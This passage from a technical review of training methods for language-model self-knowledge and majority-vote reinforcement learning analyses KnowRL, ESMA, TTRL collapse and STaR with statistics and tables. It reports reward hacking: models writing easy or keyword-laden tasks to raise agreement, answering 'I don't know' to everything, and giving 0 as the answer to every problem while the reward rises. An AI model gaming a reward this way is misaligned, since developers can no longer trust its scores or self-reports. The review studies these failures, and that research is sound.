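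The listed value may be a mistake. Kale and Nadadur used temperature 0 for the verdicts in *Line of Duty*, and the setting may have carried over. Or the prompts may have varied. One sentence in the appendix puts the three randomly chosen examples in the judging prompt, although the rest of the paper puts them in the task-writing prompt. If they were in the judging prompt, the reward would measure how little the verdict depends on the examples. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

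### The models gamed the reward

During spot checks, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had begun to write tasks that were too simple or too complex, using words and phrasings that made agreement more likely. They added filters to remove such tasks:

- Tasks that overlap too much with existing ones, as measured by ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.
- Tasks with keywords such as "image" or "video", since a text-only model easily agrees with itself that it can't make a video.
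- Tasks to which the original model assigns a very low probability as text, which tend to be garbled.

Kale and Dhami say that the filters keep difficulty balanced, but none of them measures difficulty. One of the paper's examples of a feasible task, written by Llama in round 25, is to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French. The task is fluent and contains no banned keyword, but it is far easier than the hardest tasks an 8-billion-parameter model can do.

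### Results over thirty rounds

For the intrinsic test, Kale and Dhami reused the method and plain prompts from *Line of Duty* and had each checkpoint write new tasks. The table lists the resulting accuracy as self-agreement. For the extrinsic test, they computed F1 on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions drawn from SelfAware.

| Round | Llama, self-agreement | Qwen, self-agreement | Llama, SelfAware F1 | Qwen, SelfAware F1 |
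|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.56% | 39.22% | 56.12% | 62.17% |
| 5 | 36.78% | 43.19% | 58.01% | 64.88% |
| 10 | 39.32% | 45.78% | 58.65% | 65.94% |
| 15 | 41.11% | 46.71% | 61.76% | 67.22% |
| 20 | 42.13% | 46.77% | 62.34% | 67.89% |
| 25 | 43.12% | 48.01% | 63.11% | 68.23% |
| 30 | 42.99% | 48.29% | 63.10% | 68.29% |

The abstract reports gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Llama's self-agreement rose 9.4 percentage points from 33.56%, a relative gain of 28%, and its F1 rose 7.0 points (12%). Qwen's self-agreement rose 9.1 points (23%) and its F1 rose 6.1 points (10%).

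### Which changes exceed sampling error

The intrinsic test repeats the process 250 times for each kind of task. If that means 500 tasks per checkpoint, a score near 40% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. Since the model writes new tasks each time, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.1 points and a 95% margin of about 6. The full gains of 9.4 and 9.1 points are well outside that margin. No single five-round step is. The largest are the first steps, at 3.2 points for Llama and 4.0 for Qwen, and they only just exceed one standard error.

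The sample may have been larger than 500, though. None of the fourteen accuracies corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 500 (33.56% would be 167.8 tasks). Fresh samples of 500 would usually make the scores jump by two or three points between checkpoints, but after round 10 no step in either model is larger than 1.8 points. Averaging over several runs would explain both the fractional counts and the small steps, and would mean that some of the early steps are real too.

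For F1 on 1,000 questions, the standard error is roughly one to two points, depending on the mix of errors. The standard error of a difference between two independent samples is about 1.4 to 3 points, and probably less if every checkpoint answered the same questions. The total gains again look real, but nine of the twelve steps are smaller than 1.4 points, so the table can't show whether progress stopped at round 25 or at round 15.

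These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Kale and Dhami report one training curve per model, and a second run with a different random seed might produce a different curve.

### A constant answer would score 66.7%

Yin and colleagues, who made SelfAware, compute F1 with unanswerable questions as the positive class. Let $U$ be the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags as unanswerable, and $A$ the share of answerable ones that it flags by mistake. With equal numbers of both,

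$$F_1 = \frac{2U}{1 + U + A}.$$

A model that calls everything unanswerable has $U = A = 1$ and scores 2/3, or 66.7%. (On the full dataset it scores only about 47%, so KnowRL's figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 75.5%.)

Kale and Dhami don't say which F1 they used. If they followed Yin and colleagues, Llama never reaches the score for always giving the same answer, while Qwen passes that score at round 15 and ends 1.6 points above it. If they averaged the F1 of the two classes, always giving the same answer would score only 33%, and the results would look much better.

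A model can score below a constant answer and still partly distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. For example, a model that flags 60% of unanswerable questions and 30% of answerable ones has an F1 of 63%. The more serious problem is that F1 can rise just because a model flags more questions of both kinds. Suppose it flags 50% of the unanswerable questions and 28% of the answerable ones, for an F1 of 56.2%. If both rates then rise by 17 percentage points, its F1 rises to 63.2%. This matches Llama's whole gain, but the AUROC of the model's verdicts stays at 0.61. Publishing $U$ and $A$ for each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

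SelfAware is still the more informative of the two tests. The models didn't write its questions or choose its labels, so greater consistency alone couldn't raise the score, and a model that had become consistently wrong would have scored lower. But some of the transfer may come from familiarity with the types of question. The seed tasks covered every type of infeasibility in *Line of Duty*, including questions without scientific consensus, which make up about a quarter of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. Llama's example of an infeasible task from round 25, giving a definitive account of what caused the Permian-Triassic extinction, is of this type.

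Prompting can also change the score a lot without any training. Yin and colleagues reported that adding instructions and examples to the prompt improved one GPT-3 model's F1 by 28%.

### Why self-agreement starts below 50%

All fourteen self-agreement scores are below 50%, the score a model would get by attempting every task. The five larger models in *Line of Duty* scored between 70% and 80% with the same prompts. The low scores probably reflect the strict scoring rule in *Line of Duty*, which counts a task as a disagreement if the model rejects it twice for different reasons.

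Suppose a model attempts 55% of the tasks it wrote as feasible. It rejects 90% of those it wrote as infeasible, but only 12% for the original reason. Its score is (55 + 12)/2 = 33.5%, close to Llama's starting point of 33.56%, even though 72.5% of its feasibility verdicts matched the original ones. If Kale and Dhami instead ignored the reasons, Llama's score would mean that it reversed its verdict on about two thirds of its tasks, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

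Under the strict rule, a nine-point gain could come from steadier verdicts, from steadier choices among eleven overlapping reasons, or from a drift toward attempting everything, which would pull the score up toward 50%. But that drift would probably lower F1 on SelfAware, where flagging more questions helps. A single change in the models' willingness to attempt tasks therefore can't easily explain both sets of gains, which is some evidence for KnowRL.

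### Easier tasks and unchecked ones

Each checkpoint generated its own test tasks, so the self-agreement score could also have risen because the tasks became easier to classify, which the reward encourages. Kale and Dhami print example tasks only from round 25, so readers can't compare them with tasks from the start of training.

To tell whether the model's judgment became more consistent or its tasks became easier, one could have the round 0 and round 30 checkpoints each judge the tasks written at both rounds. If the later checkpoint did better on the old tasks, its judgment would have become more consistent, whereas if both checkpoints did better on the new tasks, the tasks would have become easier. The altered tasks from Kale's work on memorization could provide a harder test of whether training makes verdicts stay the same when the wording changes slightly.

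Even these comparisons would test only consistency unless the model also attempted the tasks. Qwen's example of a feasible task is to write a program that solves the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, and then show the solution of a hard configuration, with every move and the cost values at each step. Hard configurations take dozens of moves, and a 7-billion-parameter model probably could not write all this out without a mistake. KnowRL would still give this task full reward if the model called it feasible eight times.

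Qwen's infeasible example is a request for code to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. The model could probably write such code, since simple pattern matching finds many card numbers. The request is "infeasible" only because the model shouldn't help. *Line of Duty* lists malicious requests among its reasons for infeasibility, so the label is deliberate, but the score then mixes ability with permission. Training a model to refuse such requests more consistently may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't improve the model's knowledge of what it can do.

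Kale and Dhami compare the trained models only with the untrained ones. Two other obvious comparisons would be with models fine-tuned on the 100 checked seed tasks and with models given the same training but random rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists KnowRL among methods that reward consensus, and also cites evidence that spurious rewards can improve mathematical reasoning in some models. If random rewards raised the scores here too, agreement among the votes wouldn't be the cause.

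Kale and Dhami acknowledge other limitations. They tested only in English, stopped at thirty rounds for lack of computing power, and used no model larger than 8 billion parameters. They still recommend the method for all future models, which is premature without evidence that the verdicts predict success.

### Checking self-reports against answers

The closest later work, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), has several controls that KnowRL lacks, though it isn't a replication. The researchers asked models trivia questions in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether they knew the answers. The answer key then showed whether each "yes" or "no" was right.

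Their main score comes from psychology, where researchers use it to separate self-knowledge from a general habit of saying yes. Let $H$ be the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said yes, and $F$ the same share for wrongly answered ones. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, however often that is. Park and colleagues treat 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

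They also tested three commercial models from late 2025, and the results show why a constant-answer baseline matters:

| Model | Self-report matched outcome | Match if it always said yes | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.7% | 92.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.9% | 93.2% | 0.95 |

All three models would have matched more often by claiming to know everything. Their $d'$ values show that their reports still contain information, and the model that matched most often has the lowest $d'$.

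### ESMA, a reward with outside labels

Park and colleagues' training method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), gives one point for a correct answer and one point for a self-report that matches the outcome. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly, saying yes scores $2p$ points on average and saying no scores exactly 1, so yes scores higher on average when $p$ is above 50%.

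The point for correctness is necessary. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and then to report, accurately, that it didn't know. Outside labels therefore don't stop a model from gaming a reward for self-knowledge if it can control the outcome it predicts.

ESMA doesn't use gradients. In each of 750 steps, the researchers make 32 copies of the model, add random noise to the weights of each, and score every copy on 256 examples. They then shift the model's weights toward the noise that did well. Park and colleagues chose this approach because the reward depends on two separate conversations, which they argue is hard for gradient-based training. They also tried PPO and GRPO on the same problem, with these results for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

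| Training | $d'$, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | $d'$, 3B | Accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% | 0.29 | 35.7% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 0.38 | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 0.87 | 35.0% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% | 1.02 | 51.2% |

The published rates imply that the untrained 3B model said yes for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After ESMA, these figures were 71% and 31%. Both rose, so the model became more willing to say yes, but the gap between them grew from 8 to 39 points. KnowRL's tables can't show whether its models changed in this way.

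The 3B model's jump in accuracy is odd because the model scored lower than the 1.5B model before training. ESMA may have fixed something like the format of its answers instead of adding knowledge. The 1.5B model's result is easier to interpret because its accuracy barely changed. Its 99% interval for ESMA's lead over GRPO is 0.17 to 0.29. At 14 billion parameters, the gain depended on the starting point, with $d'$ rising from 0.21 to 0.88 in the older Qwen1.5 but only from 0.90 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

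### Refusal, calibration and discrimination can move separately

Park and colleagues also trained models with methods designed for related goals. R-Tuning, the refusal-training method described earlier, raised the score it targets from 15% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but $d'$ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The trained model was slightly more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right. KnowRL's rising F1 therefore may not reflect better self-knowledge.

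A calibration method reduced the 3B model's ECE from 73% to 2% but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for ESMA. The calibration method mostly lowered the model's average confidence to a suitable level, without making the model much better at identifying its wrong answers.

ESMA has its own weakness on new questions. Without further training, $d'$ rose for all three model sizes on each of three other question sets, but the share of matching self-reports fell in four of the nine cases. For the 3B model, that share fell from 83% to 62% on NQ Open, a set of harder questions. The figures imply that the model claimed to know nearly half of the answers and got only 23% right. It had become better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its threshold for saying yes suited the easier questions it had trained on.

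Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events to test whether it was using its own knowledge or a general sense of which questions are hard. They trained it on half of the question-answer pairs, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, and then ran ESMA on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, though ESMA had never used those questions. General difficulty can't easily explain this, because the facts were unknown outside the experiment. But the model may have relied on familiar wording, since the questions it could answer were largely the ones whose wording it had already seen.

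### From knowing facts to doing tasks

Park and colleagues worked mainly with trivia, and they suggest future research on whether a model can judge if it can carry out a task. In their one test on reasoning, which used grade-school science questions, ESMA also raised $d'$, from 0.25 to 0.39 in the 3B model and from 0.19 to 0.53 in the 7B model. The same trained models scored higher on trivia, at 1.02 and 0.94.

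Other studies have compared models' predictions with outcomes, but without KnowRL's training. Barkan and colleagues had models estimate their chance of success before single coding tasks and after every tool call on longer software problems. *AwarenessBench* (2026) counts a model's "yes" as accurate if it answers the question correctly and its "no" as accurate if it fails, and averages the results over five samples per question. As with any raw match rate, a strong model can score well by always saying yes, so the score would need to be reported with $d'$ or the two separate rates.

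The same approach would work for many of KnowRL's tasks. For example, testing Qwen's 15-puzzle program on a few hundred scrambled boards would show whether "feasible" was the right verdict, and repeating the test at every fifth round would show whether the verdicts were becoming more accurate or only more uniform.

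## Training on majority votes, where agreement can rise while accuracy falls

KnowRL rewarded two models for judging consistently what they could do, but nobody checked whether those judgments were right. Other researchers have used a similar reward on mathematics problems. They sample several answers to a problem, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every sample that matches it. This training doesn't need an answer key, but researchers who have one can keep it out of training and use it to measure accuracy as agreement rises.

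This *majority-vote reward* spread in 2025 with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions without the answers. Some models trained with this reward gain nearly as much as they would from true labels, while others end up giving the same wrong answer to every question.

### What the reward does to a 60/40 split

If a model gives answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to a problem, answer $i$ earns

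$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\,a_i = \hat{a}\,],$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the most frequent answer. Suppose six of ten samples answer 12 and four answer 15. The mean reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation 0.49, so GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.82 and each 15 an advantage of −1.22. If 12 is correct, an answer key would have produced exactly the same numbers. If 15 is correct, the key would have given +1.22 to each 15 and −0.82 to each 12, so the vote pushes the model just as hard in the opposite direction.

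He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated updates lead. If each round maximizes the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the current model, the majority answer's share $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, a 60/40 split develops like this:

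| Round | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the minority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% |

Real training takes one small step per round and covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues proved that the majority answer's share still tends to 100% if that answer never changes and every update raises its share.

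With few samples, the majority answer can change by luck. An answer that the model gives 60% of the time wins the majority vote about 95% of the time with 64 samples, but only about 71% of the time with eight, if a coin toss settles ties. Training on small groups of samples therefore sometimes rewards the less common answer, which helps if that answer is right.

Training on majority votes is worse for calibration than for accuracy, and can ruin calibration even when it raises accuracy. Suppose a model's samples split 60/40 between two answers on each of 100 questions, and the majority answer is right on 60 questions and the minority answer on the other 40. If we treat an answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence in it, calibration is perfect, and a single sample is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the model is then trained until it always gives the majority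 answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but confidence rises to 100% on every question, so ECE goes from 0 to 0.40.

### Runs that tracked agreement and accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and plotted accuracy alongside the share of samples that gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster than under training with true labels and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125 and did not fall in this run, ending at 22.1%, up from 7.5% before training. Because nearly all the samples agreed despite this low accuracy, the model was badly overconfident by any measure based on agreement.

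Training with true labels reached 62.7%. Some of that lead is probably memorization, since the model trained on the answers to the same 30 problems it was tested on.

Other runs went much worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print two of the model's responses from step 846, one to a question about a sucrose solution and one to a question about the top speed of a wheel. In both, the model reasons to the correct result (68.4 g of sucrose and $\tau_0/k$) but then gives 0 as its final answer. Both responses earned the full reward because every other sample had also answered 0. Rahman and colleagues write that the model did this regardless of the problem, but they show only these two responses.

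Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned of this problem in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, giving the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. They proposed rewarding answers whose intermediate reasoning steps already point to the same conclusion. Such a reward might have helped in the science run, since the reasoning there pointed to 68.4 g rather than 0.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) had already reported the same pattern. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. In the extreme case, the model gave the same answer to every problem.

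He and colleagues compared training on majority votes with training on true labels, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-label run on three competition benchmarks. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, so the reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

### Early collapse, late collapse and no collapse

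The number of training problems matters a great deal, and in an unexpected direction. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Subsets of 32 and 128 were stable, while those of 512 and more collapsed. They repeated the 32, 128 and 512 runs with three random seeds and got the same split. The starting model matters too, as these majority-vote runs from the same study show:

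| Model | Training problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Stable for 600 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 40 (a test set, AMC23) | Accuracy rose and stayed up |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | about 17,000, most stable settings | Collapsed at around step 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 17,000 | Collapsed by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 17,000 | Over 80% of rewards still correct |
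| Llama-3.1-8B | about 17,000 | Collapsed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | about 17,000 | Rose at first, collapsed later |

The DeepSeek and Tulu models are fine-tuned versions, and each lasted longer than the base model from its family. Similarly, of the models Rahman and colleagues tried, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, improved under majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B initially failed, but it began to learn from majority votes after they fine-tuned it on 43,500 solutions with the full reasoning written out. It learned more if they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not help.

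He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the penalty for straying from the starting model, and the number of samples per problem. These changes mostly delayed the decline in accuracy, which still occurred under nearly every setting.

They also tested four rewards that use the model's token probabilities instead of a vote. One of these, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. It degraded about as slowly as majority voting, but in the runs by Rahman and colleagues it collapsed in every setting. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on *entropy*, the uncertainty in the model's predictions, made responses repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict. Voting on final answers doesn't reward either of these faults.

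The step at which a model collapses may help predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with true labels. Across seven models, collapse came between steps 14 and 195 under deliberately harsh settings, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. He et al. recommend the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a base model and say it requires no labels. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the ones true labels would give, and finding that point seems to require labels.

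### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training on majority votes can work even though wrong votes push the model the wrong way. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the 60/40 example should consider the whole batch instead of a single problem, because a training step adds up the pushes from every problem in the batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights. At the batch sizes they measured, a problem's own push accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other problems account for the rest.

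In the first batch of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems where true labels give any signal. The majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

Whether wrong votes matter then depends on how they add up. Pushes that point the same way grow in proportion to the batch size $B$, while pushes in unrelated directions partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{B}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong majority. In a very large batch, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, settles at

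$$R = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct pushes, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely each kind lines up from one problem to the next. If the errors have nothing in common, $\rho_e$ is zero and so is $R$, even if most of the votes are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base under different rewards. The last column gives the estimated cosine between each reward's average update and the one from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

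| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| A learned reward model | n/a | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | n/a | −0.42 |

The two rows at 20.4% contain the same number of errors, but only the errors that follow a common rule do damage. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested.

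Other results fit this account. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true labels with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama got worse from 50%. He and colleagues trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority vote was wrong on nearly all of them. The model's confidence in its wrong answers to those problems rose steadily, but it still improved on two competition benchmarks.

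But this result is about single steps early in training, and Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for about 20 steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true-label rewards. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would.

The gap between the average majority-vote reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in the run with true labels. So agreement was already diverging from accuracy in the majority-vote run, even though that run was short and had not collapsed.

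### How one answer can take over every problem

The cancelling argument leaves the dependence on dataset size unexplained, since more problems ought to mean more cancelling. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, suggests that problems are coupled through the weights they share. In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are

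$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, $v$ is shared by all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ could be a general tendency to give short answers, or to answer 0.

Two processes then race each other. Each problem sharpens toward its own majority answer, but with $N$ problems it gets only $1/N$ of the training, so this slows down as $N$ grows. The common part $v$ collects a push from every problem, so its speed doesn't depend on $N$. While most problems are still undecided, a small accidental lean in $v$ feeds on itself. With few problems, every answer is settled before the lean has grown large. With many, the lean wins and all problems end up with the same answer. The crossover comes at about

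$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial lean and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. Doubling the coupling cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter.

This would explain why training on 32 problems is safe. The model's votes on them quickly become unanimous, and GRPO gives every answer in a unanimous group zero advantage, so further training changes the model little. The explanation also fits the finding that less certain base models collapse sooner.

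Ding tested the idea in simulations and in a small Transformer that compared sums of digits, not in a language model. A version of the network designed to have no common direction never collapsed, and adding one back made it collapse. That is good evidence for the mechanism in this setting. However, forecasts of whether an individual network would collapse were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the pooled answers varied stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over.

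The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both attribute falling accuracy to errors that point in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found almost no common direction in the first steps of training, and Ding describes how a very small one could grow over hundreds of steps. The obvious test would be to track a language model from the first steps through hundreds more, using the same measurements throughout, but nobody has done this yet.

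### Errors that come back every time

Taking more samples corrects a majority vote only if the model's errors vary between samples, and *Too Consistent to Detect* found many errors that don't. In the training studies, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. When Wilson and colleagues compared two independent halves of the samples, only around 7% of the problems with a wrong majority in one half had a correct majority in the other.

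Training then tends to reinforce these errors. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL. Across their runs, accuracy worsened on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from problems the model could already solve, on which it became more reliable. The differences between models on MATH-500 are large:

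| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B avoided nearly all of this damage because its majority answer was already right on most problems. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though more than half of its problems got worse. If all of those problems had become completely wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, so either the model still solved many of them some of the time or the two figures come from different checkpoints. Lin and colleagues describe the damage as irreversible, which seems too strong for the whole group of problems that got worse.

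On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won nearly 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues propose tracking the *flip rate*, which is how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. It requires no labels, and it dropped before accuracy did. But it also drops when a model settles on the right answer, so a drop doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Their method, which weakens or skips updates on suspicious problems, raised average accuracy over TTRL by 2 to 5 percentage points on the three models.

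### When agreement equals accuracy

A theorem called the *generalization disagreement equality* seems to offer a way to measure accuracy without labels. Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and found that the rate at which two of them disagreed on new images was close to their error rate. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble of classifiers is calibrated.

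The proof carries over to sampled answers. Let $q_k$ be the share of a model's samples that give answer $k$ to a question, and let $z_k$ be 1 if $k$ is correct and 0 if not. Two independent samples agree on $k$ with probability $q_k^2$, and one sample gives a correct $k$ with probability $q_k z_k$. Averaged over questions,

$$\text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k^2\Big], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k z_k\Big].$$

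Under calibration, a fraction $q$ of all answers with a share of $q$ are correct, so the average of $z_k$ among answers with the same share is $q_k$. Replacing $z_k$ with $q_k$ turns the right-hand formula into the left-hand one, so agreement equals accuracy and disagreement equals error.

Without that assumption, all one can say is

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k\,(z_k - q_k)\Big].$$

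The term in brackets is the difference between accuracy and confidence, which is what a calibration test measures. Anyone who uses the equality to estimate accuracy without labels assumes this difference is zero.

On the 100 questions with 60/40 splits, two samples agree 52% of the time, whatever the correct answers are. Accuracy depends on how often the majority is right. It is 60% if the majority is right on all 100 questions, 52% if it is right on 60, as calibration requires, and 46% if it is right on 30. After majority-vote training has made every vote unanimous, agreement is 100%, and accuracy is 100%, 60% or 30% in those three cases.

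Agreement is therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy when someone has checked it against labels on similar questions and training has not rewarded it since. The second condition is easy to overlook. A developer might find that agreement tracks accuracy well at the first checkpoint, then use it to monitor a training run that rewards agreement. The first check is very weak evidence that agreement still tracks accuracy at later checkpoints.

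### Buying a few true labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, confirmed that wrong majority votes cause the collapse. When they used the answer key to remove problems with a wrong majority from training, accuracy stayed stable. They then asked how well training would work if a developer bought true labels for 20% of the problems.

Some true labels help training more than others. One way to rank them is to take the list of advantages that the vote gives to a group of samples, subtract the list that the true label would give, and measure the length of the difference. For the ten samples split 60/40, the length is 0 if the majority is right and about 6.3 if the minority is right. If neither answer is right, the true label gives every sample an advantage of zero, and the length is about 3.2. A label helps most where the model sometimes finds the right answer but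 a wrong answer gets more votes.

Computing this score requires the true label, so the paper's method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to predict the score from the spread of answers, the response lengths and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority vote for problems where it looks reliable, obtains true labels where the predicted score is highest, and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

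| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Vote plus 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% of problems helped very little, because the other 80% still included the wrong votes. Training on only the labelled problems worked better than training on both the labels and the votes. CARE came within about a point of full labelling on the smallest and largest models and closed a little over half of the gap on the middle one. Much of its benefit probably comes from dropping doubtful problems, since even choosing which problems to label by the true score, which no developer could do in practice, scored lower than CARE when the other votes stayed in.

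The labels CARE collects can't also be used to test calibration, because CARE picks problems on which the vote is probably wrong. Measuring the gap between agreement and accuracy requires a separate random sample at each checkpoint, or one fixed random sample kept out of training. With 400 labelled questions, the standard error of accuracy would be at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps in the collapsed runs.

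## Repeated self-training on answers checked against a key

CARE needed true labels for a fifth of its problems. A developer with an answer key for every problem can use a simpler loop, in which the model solves the problems and then trains on the solutions with correct answers. The best-known version is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a few worked examples. In each round, the current model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. They then fine-tuned the original model on the solutions whose answers matched the key, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's solutions. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model reached 72.5% accuracy, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

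The loop produces no training data from problems the model never solves, because all of its solutions to them are discarded. For these problems, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. The model still never trained on a wrong solution.

### What a model doesn't learn from its successes

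Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$, and let $z(y)$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. Training on the correct solutions pushes the weights, on average, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[z(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big] = \nabla \sum_y p(y)\,z(y),$$

which is the direction that raises accuracy fastest. Zelikman and colleagues note that STaR therefore approximates reinforcement learning with a reward only for right answers, which, as in RLVR, takes no account of confidence.

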